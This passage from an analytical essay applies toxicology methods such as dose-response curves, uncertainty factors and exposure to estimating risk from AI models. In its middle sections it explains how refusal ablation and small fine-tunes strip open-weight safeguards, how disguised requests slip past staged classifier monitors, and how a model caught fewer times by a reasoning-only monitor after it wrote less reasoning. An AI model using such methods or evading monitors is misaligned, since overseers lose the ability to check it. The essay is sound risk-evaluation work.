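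Kristina Thayer and colleagues replied in 2005, in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions*, that a change that looks beneficial in one organ may be harmful in another, and that a dose that helps a healthy adult may harm a child or someone already ill. Many of Calabrese's examples involve growth or survival in plants, microbes and cells, which is weak evidence about cancer in people.

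Standard animal studies can't settle this dispute either. If 10% of undosed rats develop tumours and a low dose reduces the rate to 7%, a group of 50 would have an average of 3.5 rats with tumours instead of 5, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Hormesis probably does occur in some cases, but a regulator would need much stronger evidence before allowing an exposure on the grounds that it might be good for people.

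### Formaldehyde and radiation

A safety limit can depend heavily on the assumed dose-response curve, as it does for formaldehyde, a gas people breathe from some wood products, vehicle exhaust and smoke. Thomas Monticello and colleagues reported in 1996 that rats breathing up to 2 parts per million developed no nasal cancers. The rate was about 1% at 6 parts per million, 22% at 10 and 47% at 15. A straight line from zero to the top dose would have predicted 19% at 6 parts per million, so the curve for rats clearly bends in this range.

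EPA nevertheless used a straight line in its August 2024 assessment, but based it on deaths from cancer of the upper throat among industrial workers. It estimated about one extra cancer per 100,000 people for each microgram of formaldehyde per cubic metre of the air they breathe throughout their lives. Using human data avoids the step from rats to people, but there were only a small number of these deaths, many of them at one factory. EPA did not think the evidence on how formaldehyde causes cancer was strong enough to justify a threshold.

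In December 2025, EPA's chemicals office proposed the opposite approach for its separate review under the Toxic Substances Control Act. It would use an exposure level that prevents irritation of the eyes and airways, on the theory that this would also protect people from cancer. The theory is plausible for nasal tumours, which appear in rats at doses that badly damage the lining of the nose. The theory is harder to defend for leukaemia, which EPA's 2024 assessment had also linked to formaldehyde, because nobody has established how inhaled formaldehyde would cause it. The agency had changed its judgment about low doses, although the rat tumour evidence was the same in both reviews.

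US policy on radiation has moved in the same direction. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, rejected three petitions to abandon the linear assumption. In May 2025 President Trump directed the commission to reconsider it in Executive Order 14300, which described the models behind existing limits as scientifically unsound but contained no new measurements. In 2023, David Richardson and colleagues had estimated that deaths from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of radiation among about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. The increase per gray was no smaller among workers with low total doses. The study can't rule out every other difference between workers, such as smoking, but it is direct evidence about people at fairly low doses.

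### Looking for a dose in AI safeguards

To draw a similar curve for an AI model, an assessor would need a unit for measuring how much protection is in place. Toxicologists can measure a dose in milligrams, and 10 milligrams is twice as much as 5. Safeguards have no comparable unit, and measurements of the same model under different conditions suggest that none would work well.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on cybersecurity requests at two levels of access. The model completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard access and 92% with "Daybreak Blue", the level for vetted defenders. Its completion rate on red-teaming requests rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But with Daybreak Blue it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of wide-ranging cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose. The change in access therefore removed nearly all the protection against some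 requests and very little against others.

A user either has vetted access or doesn't, so no account gives a user the success rate of about 47% that lies midway between 2.4% and 92%. Interpolating between the two rates is legitimate for estimating a group's average. If 1% of the people making such requests had Daybreak Blue and the rest had standard access, the average completion rate would be about 3.3%. That average varies with the share of people who have each kind of access, which is a measure of exposure. The 2.4% is also not an attacker's success rate, since OpenAI was checking whether the model helps defenders.

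Another of OpenAI's tests shows that even a single safeguard can vary in strength. OpenAI measured how often models in simulated workplaces caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which instructs the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

| Model | Misaligned outcomes without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
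|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

An assessor might have concluded from the three older models that the policy prevents about 60% of these outcomes. That estimate would give a rate of 1.4% for Astra, less than half the actual 3.0%. The policy probably helped Astra less because Astra's training had already made it careful in many of the situations where the policy helped the older models. The remaining failures may be cases where Astra doesn't detect that it should ask.

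The overall rate also combines failures that the policy affected differently. With the policy, Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks went from 4.3% to 4.5%. The rise in leaks is small enough to be chance, but an assessor worried about leaks shouldn't count on the policy to reduce them. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so none of the rates is an estimate for ordinary office work.

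### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model because they have its weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, measured what happens when they do. It tested two older model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (weights).

The researchers removed safeguards in two ways. The first was fine-tuning, or further training, on just 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The second was refusal ablation, which requires no training. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction, r, associated with refusing, then removed it from the model's weights by replacing each weight matrix W with W − r rᵀW / ‖r‖².

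The researchers measured knowledge with mild multiple-choice questions and compliance with openly dangerous requests, as in the earlier comparison of o1 and GPT-4o. The requests here included 283 about biological weapons. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of these, although one 70-billion-parameter version complied much more often. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but hardly changed scores on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest with or without safeguards.

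Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's knowledge by its compliance and call the result effective dangerous capability. A model with 85% knowledge and 5% compliance scores 0.04, and one with 85% knowledge and 95% compliance scores 0.81. The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed. The gap was wider for larger models because they knew more but, with safeguards on, mostly refused as reliably as the smaller ones. A developer who tested only the protected versions would have seen little change across sizes.

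The product is only a rough measure. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25 by guessing. Multiplying is also valid only if a model knows as much about the requests it refuses as about those it answers. The researchers warn that the measure will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at mild ones.

How the refusals were removed also affected the result. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while refusal ablation hardly affected it. Two versions without refusals can therefore differ in how useful they are to an attacker. A shorter account, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (2025), notes that the work used small datasets and only two removal methods, so other attacks might bring out more capability.

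These results apply most directly to open-weight models. The toolkit doesn't measure how filters, monitors and account bans would change the gap for a model that people use through a company's own service.

### Why the barriers interact

Suppose an unprotected model helps with 90% of malicious requests. Refusal training alone stops nine in ten of these, leaving 9%, and a classifier alone does the same. If the two safeguards fail independently, using both leaves 0.9%. If the same requests get past both, the model still helps with 9%. Testing each safeguard separately can't show which case applies, although the model helps with ten times as many malicious requests in the second.

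OpenAI tries to make its biological safeguards fail independently by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers. But the second stage of its monitoring depends on the first by design. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and only conversations flagged by it or another first-stage classifier go to a slower, more thorough monitor. If an attacker disguises a request well enough to avoid being flagged, it never reaches that monitor, however good the monitor is.

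A model can also weaken a safeguard by changing how it behaves. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and used a monitor that could read only the model's reasoning. The monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention it. When the prompt did, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, even though OpenAI hadn't asked the model to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all.

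A complicated jailbreak may get past a safeguard but distract the model and make its help worse, just as fine-tuning made the trivia answers worse. OpenAI therefore checks whether a successful jailbreak reduces the model's ability before deciding how serious it is. An assessor who combined a jailbreak's success rate with the guardrails-off score would ignore this loss of ability and could overstate the risk.

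What counts as "fully in place" varies by product. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned actions covers Astra in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding tool, but not in one of its older programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation. A result from testing ChatGPT with safeguards on may therefore be wrong for another company's product built on the same model.

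### Where a curve can still help

Some conditions in AI tests behave more like doses. Evaluators can measure the number of attempts an attacker makes, the number of examples used to fine-tune a model, or the computing power spent on a task, and plot the success rate against each.

The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt against Astra had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 0.59%, and an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

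This extrapolation is probably too high for attackers who repeat the same methods, because the easier scenarios account for most of the early successes and later attempts add less. It could be too low for attackers who learn from their failures. As in toxicology, the curve is most reliable within the tested range, but here a tester can usually extend that range by running more attempts.

### Testing the configurations in between

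Evaluators can avoid extrapolating the effect of safeguards by testing the configurations that people will actually encounter. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, described earlier, shows why this matters. If refusal training and classifiers had each provided half the protection on the DNA-screening task, the model should have refused about 50% of requests with the classifiers turned off. Instead, the early version refused almost none and the updated version refused all of them. Both results would have been consistent with a model that refused every request under full safeguards and none without any, so those two end points alone could not have predicted either result.

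Four safeguards that can each be on or off give 16 configurations, and varying the product or account type adds more. But evaluators can learn most of what they need from ten: all four on, all four off, each one off while the others stay on, and each one on by itself. Turning off one safeguard at a time shows whether the others are enough if an attacker defeats it. Testing each safeguard alone shows how much it can do, which helps explain why a combination is strong or weak.

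Testers should also look for new attacks in each configuration, because a fixed list of prompts can make the combined guardrails look stronger than they are. A prompt designed to get past refusals may do badly against a classifier that a different prompt could beat. Account bans are harder to include because they work over days or weeks and depend on what a user does across many conversations.

When a configuration is untested, a reasonable default is to assume that a safeguard has no effect unless someone has measured its effect in combination with the others. The assessor would use the result from the closest tested configuration with fewer safeguards, or the guardrails-off score if there is no other. Like linear extrapolation to low doses in toxicology, this will usually overstate the risk, and it gives a developer who disagrees a reason to produce better evidence. It could occasionally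 understate the risk, because a safeguard can have side effects, such as making users less watchful.

For Zero Energy, the default would leave a success rate near 100% for a malicious user of the public GPT-6.2 Astra who already had a foothold in that network. That rate is almost certainly too high. Testers could replace it by doing 12 more runs with the safeguards on, which would cost only about $2,000 at the median cost of the original runs, plus whatever they spent looking for jailbreaks.

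## Correcting for the gap between test tasks and real harm

Rerunning Zero Energy with the safeguards on would give a better estimate for public users, but the target would still be a simulated network where nobody works and nobody loses anything. Scores on biology benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) are even further from real harm, because someone would still have to do the work in a laboratory. Toxicologists usually correct for a similar gap with uncertainty factors. AI evaluators have no agreed factors, but they have begun to measure the gap in trials with human volunteers and to estimate it with risk models.

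### The factor of 100

In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed limiting people's intake of a food additive to a hundredth of the dose that had caused no harm in long-term animal studies. They reasoned that people may be more sensitive than the test animals, that some people are more sensitive than others, and that a small group of animals can't represent a whole population. They chose the factor of 100 by judgment rather than calculating it from data.

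Suppose rats can take 10 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight every day without ill effects. Dividing by 100 gives a limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, or 7 milligrams a day for a person weighing 70 kilograms. Regulators treat this as a dose very unlikely to harm anyone. It isn't an estimate of the dose at which harm begins or of the probability of harm at higher doses.

Toxicologists later explained the 100 as ten for differences between species times ten for differences between people, and in 1993 the British toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each ten into two factors. He assigned 4 to how the body absorbs, breaks down and removes a substance, and 2.5 to how strongly tissues respond to the amount that reaches them. A World Health Organization programme adopted this split for differences between species in 1994, but used two equal factors of about 3.2 for differences between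 people.

Because the factors are separate, toxicologists can replace one of them when they have data. If people and rats remove the chemical equally fast, the 4 becomes 1, the total factor is 1 × 2.5 × 10 = 25, and the limit rises to 0.4 milligrams per kilogram. If people remove it eight times more slowly, the 4 becomes 8, the total factor is 8 × 2.5 × 10 = 200, and the limit falls to 0.05 milligrams per kilogram.

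Such differences vary a lot between substances. The National Academies cite a correlation of only 0.55 between the share of a swallowed drug that reaches the bloodstream in rats and the share that does in people, so the rat figure accounts for about 30% of the variation among drugs in people. Rats and people absorb drugs through the gut at similar rates, but their guts and livers often break the drugs down differently.

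### Body size and distributions

Small animals usually remove chemicals faster, for their weight, than large ones. Toxicologists therefore often assume that equivalent total doses rise with body weight to the power of three quarters. To convert an animal dose in milligrams per kilogram to its human equivalent, they multiply it by (animal weight / human weight)^¼. For a 250-gram rat and a 70-kilogram person, the multiplier is 0.24, so 10 milligrams per kilogram in the rat corresponds to 2.4 in the person.

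The US Environmental Protection Agency has recommended this scaling as its default for swallowed chemicals since 2011. After scaling, it generally divides by 3 for the remaining differences between species and by 10 for differences between people. In this example, the result is 0.08, close to the 0.1 from the older method. If the same dose had come from a study of 30-gram mice, the limit would be about 0.05, but the older method would still give 0.1 because it divides by 100 for both mice and rats.

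It is also hard to tell how cautious a fixed factor is. Suppose the factor needed for species differences varies by chemical, with a median of 3.2, and 10 is enough for 95% of chemicals. Suppose the same is true of the factor for differences between people. If the two vary independently and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a combined factor of about 51 is enough for 95% of chemicals, and 100 is enough for 99%. Multiplying the two factors of 10 therefore raises the coverage from 95% to 99%, although nobody chose 99% as the target.

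Weihsueh Chiu and Wout Slob proposed a general method of this kind in 2015, based on work for the World Health Organization. They replace each factor with a distribution and combine the distributions to get a range for the dose at which a stated share of people, such as 1%, would have an effect of a stated size. A regulator can then choose how much risk and uncertainty to accept. But the method needs data on how people and animals differ, and it can fail if the animals lack the process that causes the harm.

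### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody. The German company TeGenero had developed it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a receptor on T cells (white blood cells that help direct the immune response), and activates the cells without the second signal they normally need. Six men received the drug and two received a placebo.

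Macaque monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram a week for four weeks. Adjusted for body size, this corresponded to 16 milligrams per kilogram in people, and the usual safety factor of ten would have allowed a first dose of 1.6. TeGenero chose 0.1, 1/500 of the monkeys' dose and 1/160 of its human equivalent.

Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes, the six men who had received the drug developed headaches, muscle pain, nausea and fever, and their blood pressure fell. Their T cells had triggered a massive release of cytokines, proteins that drive inflammation. All six were critically ill within a day, with lung and kidney damage. They survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers. Britain's medicines regulator found no contamination or dosing mistake that would explain the reaction.

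TeGenero had chosen macaques because the antibody attaches to their CD28 about as well as to the human version. In 2010 David Eastwood and colleagues reported that CD4+ effector memory T cells, which probably caused the reaction, carry CD28 in people but not in macaques. An uncertainty factor allows for people reacting at lower doses than animals do, but it can't correct a dose that seemed safe only because the animals lacked the receptor on the relevant cells. Tests on human blood cells had also failed to reveal the danger, because the cells reacted strongly only when researchers fixed the antibody to a surface.

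An expert group led by Gordon Duff investigated the trial for the British government and recommended basing first doses on what a drug is expected to do in people, as well as on the highest dose that seemed safe in animals. The trial's dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram was enough to occupy about 90% of the men's CD28 receptors. In a simple binding model, the occupied share is C / (C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half the receptors. Reducing the share from 90% to 10% requires reducing C from 9K to K/9, so the dose would have to be 81 times lower, or about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram.

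The European Medicines Agency adopted new guidance in 2007. Under it, developers of high-risk drugs estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. If different methods give different first doses, they should normally use the lowest. They should also give the drug to one person and wait before dosing the next. In 2014 Paula Tabares and colleagues reported giving the same antibody to 30 healthy volunteers without a cytokine storm. The doses started at a thousandth of the 2006 dose and went no higher than about a fourteenth. The agency extended its guidance to later doses in 2017, after a volunteer died in a French trial of a different drug at a dose well above the trial's first.

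AI evaluators can make the same mistake by testing the wrong people. A trial with novices may find little danger because they can't recognise bad advice, whereas an experienced biologist could correct the advice and use it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A human uplift trial is the most direct way to measure how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the model or only ordinary tools, then compare how the two groups do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies were much shorter or had ten or fewer participants.

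The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Seventy-six used the internet without AI, while the other 77 also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

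Participants worked on five tasks that together imitate much of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants had goals and a stocked laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among those who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). People with AI also got further in most tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

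These results don't rule out substantial uplift. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

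After seeing the results, the researchers combined evidence from all the tasks in one statistical model. In that model, the average success rate for a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data but depends on more assumptions, including about how similar the tasks are.

### The same models on benchmarks

The models looked much more capable on written questions. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and whose researcher helped run the trial. Participants in the trial could use o3 but still mostly failed to complete the core tasks.

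In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer instead of working in a laboratory. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the accuracy rate was about 3.4 times as high. The table compares results from the two studies.

| Task | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
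|---|---|---|---|
| All computer-based tests, adjusted accuracy | Over 17% | About 5% | About 3.4 |
| One coding task on DNA fragments, average score | 0.778 | 0.167 | 4.7 |
| Long written virology answers, average score | 0.534 | 0.582 | 0.9 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The uplift was generally larger on computer tasks than in the laboratory, but it also varied widely among the computer tasks. A developer that had used only the coding task would have had a very different impression of the uplift from one that had used only the written answers.

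The gap may exist partly because novices lacked tacit knowledge, such as how to keep cells free of contamination, which people learn by practising and watching others. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants may also not have used the models as effectively as they could. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

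The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND to examine participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. For the DNA task, participants had to choose pieces from a set, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method.

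Twelve people in the AI group succeeded at the DNA task. That is 21% of the 56 who seemed to have chosen correctly, but 41% of the 29 who actually had. Lack of manual skill was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with poorly written prompts. This is a good reason to expect more uplift now, but correct answers to old prompts don't show that a novice could finish the experiment with a model's help. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with stronger models as future work. SecureBio used benchmarks to assess GPT-6.2 Astra's biological ability that autumn and found no distinct jump over earlier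 models.

Some evidence on experts comes from later models. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for dangerous biological work, scoring an average of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The uplift was significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable. The task was also on paper, so the result doesn't show whether AI would have helped the biologists in a laboratory.

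Researchers also disagree about how much novices' failures should reassure a developer. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since more than half the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But few people in either group completed the whole sequence, and the trial didn't require them to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. An attacker would have to do both, although a determined one might also take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

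Better benchmarks could narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, rather than the tidier images chosen for scientific papers. A model that reads messy images well could suggest corrections for some of a novice's mistakes, but the novice would still have to carry them out.

### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

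Nobody can run a randomised trial of real cyberattacks, so researchers have tried to calculate the harm. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, began with *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked scores on one benchmark to one part of a risk model. Later that year, SaferAI set out a general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to nine kinds of attack.

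They start by describing an attack, such as a moderately skilled criminal group using ransomware against a small company. They break the attack into steps that must all succeed, including getting into the network, gaining more control and moving to other computers. Next, they estimate the annual harm without AI:

expected harm = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

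Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those extremes. They discuss their answers and estimate again. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

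Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, and a successful attack causes $200,000 in damage. An attempt has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. All five steps succeed in 3.1% of attempts, so the expected annual damage is about $6 million. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, 7.8% of attempts succeed and the expected damage rises to about $16 million. An expert who thought the chance at each step would be 70% would estimate about $34 million. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore become large disagreements about the total damage.

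For the ransomware attack, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. They also varied more for harder benchmark tasks. A minority of very high estimates pulled the average increase in harm above at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes in the experts' combined distribution.

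Expert estimates take so long to collect that Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts for the other attacks. For the ransomware attack, where they had both kinds of estimate, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were as much as 70% lower. The human experts predicted far larger increases in total harm than the model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. In seven of the nine attacks, the estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

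Another weakness is that benchmarks can become too easy. When Murray and colleagues did the work, the best model solved 55% of Cybench, one of their two benchmarks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the best score at about 93% and excluded Cybench for being too easy. A risk model built on such a benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both solve nearly everything, even if one is much more dangerous. Multiplying the factors can also miss how they affect one another. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals may try them, while companies that lose more money may improve their defences.

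### A calculation for public access

Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula to compare ways of releasing a model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimate how much a model about as capable as Mythos Preview, which took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, would add to that cost. To account for the type of access, they multiply the added harm by 1 for public access through a company's service, by less for restricted access, and possibly by more for published weights.

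In the researchers' main calculation, a developer would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. If the added harm is proportional to the worldwide cost of cybercrime, the uncertainty in that cost alone means the 1.5% could be anywhere from about 0.75% to 7.5%. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the access multipliers, which are the researchers' own guesses.

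Their proposed warning level doesn't depend on this calculation. It applies as soon as a model's rate of complete takeovers on a standard test network is clearly above zero, whatever the estimated cost in dollars. For biology, they decided there was too little evidence to support any number. That was reasonable, because just nine people in total completed the core tasks in the only large laboratory trial.

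Other researchers ask experts about the final outcome more directly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, considers a case in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. In a pilot survey, this assumption roughly tripled the median estimate of the chance that a worm (self-spreading malicious software) would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Median estimates of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold. These are opinions about a hypothetical ability, so an assessor would still need to determine whether a particular model provides it.

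### Whether AI has a factor of its own

The two biology studies don't provide a reliable factor for converting benchmark uplift into laboratory uplift. AI multiplied novices' accuracy by about 3.4 on the computer and their success by about 1.42 in the laboratory, which suggests dividing benchmark uplift by 2.4. But the interval for the laboratory result alone gives factors from 1.3 to 4.6. The two studies also used different participants and tasks, and a factor based on models from 2025 may not apply to models that no longer make the same mistakes.

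The best argument for a fixed factor is that toxicologists adopted a safety factor of 100 before they had much evidence for it. A shared convention makes assessments comparable and leaves companies less room to choose a convenient number. However, toxicologists divide a dose to make a limit stricter, whereas dividing a dangerous-capability score would make a model look safer, so too large a factor could lead a developer to use safeguards that are too weak.

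Even a reliable measure of uplift would not convert directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They presumably thought that some such outbreaks would not involve novices using AI, and that most novices would never try to cause one. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), the researchers convert a benchmark's failure rate into expected cost in a worked example, but decline to propose a universal conversion.

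No fixed correction factor is justified yet. It is safer not to discount a dangerous score until someone has run a trial with similar users, a similar task and a model of similar strength. The assessor can then use the cautious end of the trial's interval. For novices doing a typical laboratory task with mid-2025 models, this means assuming that AI makes them up to 2.62 times as successful, rather than using the central estimate of 1.42. No laboratory trial of that size has measured the effect for experts or for novices using GPT-6.2 Astra.

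## Estimating how often the system is met without working guardrails

Researchers in the Active Site trial gave novices access to models without safety classifiers. Someone planning an attack would have to get such a model another way, so the risk also depends on how often people succeed in doing so. In the corresponding step in toxicology, called exposure assessment, toxicologists estimate how much of a chemical is in food, air or water and how much people take in. They also look at how intake varies, because a few heavy consumers can face a much larger risk than the average person.

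### The margin of exposure

The margin of exposure is the point of departure divided by people's exposure. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority calculated it for acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy foods such as potatoes. The authority's point of departure was 170 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, the lower limit on the dose that causes tumours in 10% of animals. In the groups that ate the least acrylamide, average intake was about 0.4 micrograms per kilogram a day, so the margin was 170 / 0.4 = 425. Toddlers who ate a lot of it took in up to 3.4 micrograms per kilogram a day, so their margin was as low as 50.

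For chemicals that damage DNA, the authority considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern. This is the usual factor of 100 for differences between species and between people, multiplied by another 100, partly because the point of departure is a dose that already causes tumours. If risk is proportional to dose, a margin of 10,000 corresponds to a lifetime risk of one in 100,000, and a margin of 425 to about one in 4,250. The true risk from acrylamide may be much lower, since studies of people have found no consistent link with cancer.

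AI evaluators can estimate exposure, which here means contact with a dangerous ability while safeguards are absent or failing. They can't calculate the same ratio, because safeguards are not a dose.

### Whether exposure should count at all

Some laws require regulators to ignore exposure. The best known is the Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed for food additives in 1958 and extended to colourings in 1960. The clause bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving an additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose people receive. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two cosmetic dyes anyway, because it estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 9 million for one and one in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the clause had no exception for trivial risks.

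The FDA applied the clause again in January 2025, when it banned Red Dye No. 3 from food and oral medicines. Male rats given very large amounts of the dye had developed thyroid tumours. The FDA said the hormonal process behind those tumours does not occur in people, who also typically consume far less of the dye. The reasoning that cleared saccharin would probably have kept the dye on the market. But consumer groups had petitioned for a ban, and the law gave the agency no discretion.

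The International Agency for Research on Cancer also classifies hazards without considering exposure, although it doesn't ban anything. It sorts substances into four groups (carcinogenic, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic and not classifiable) by how strong the evidence is, not by how much cancer they cause. Processed meat is therefore in the same group as tobacco, even though smoking is far more dangerous. In July 2023 the agency classed the sweetener aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. On the same day, an international committee on food additives left the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A person weighing 70 kilograms would have to drink more than nine cans of diet soda a day to exceed that, assuming 300 milligrams of aspartame a can.

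People who favour hazard-based rules have good reasons to distrust estimates of low-dose risk. Estimates for saccharin differed by a factor of five million, and a manufacturer can dispute such numbers for years while its product stays on sale. Exposure also changes with people's habits. Consumers lose little if a ban on a food dye turns out to be unnecessary.

Critics reply that a rule that ignores dose treats trivial and serious risks alike and can increase total risk. In *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), a National Research Council committee warned that the Delaney Clause kept out new pesticides with a slight cancer risk while more dangerous older ones remained in use. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause in 1996.

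Both arguments apply to AI. A rule based only on capability is easier to defend for published weights than for a hosted service. A developer can't control exposure after releasing weights, but can limit access to a hosted service and measure how well the limits work. Banning the hosted service would also deprive defenders of a useful tool.

### Five routes to an unprotected model

The assessor has to estimate exposure separately for each route, because different protections remain and different quantities matter.

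| Route | Protection that remains | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a public service's safeguards | Any safeguards the attacker hasn't beaten, such as account bans | Number of attackers, attempts by each, and success rate per attempt |
| Vetted access | Identity checks and monitoring | Number of approved accounts, and how often someone steals or misuses one |
| Open weights | None that the developer controls | Number of people who want to do harm and can run the model |
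| Theft of weights | None after the theft | Yearly chance of a theft, and what the thief could do |
| Developers' own tests | Whatever contains the test | Number of agents, and how often containment fails |

### How repeated attempts add up

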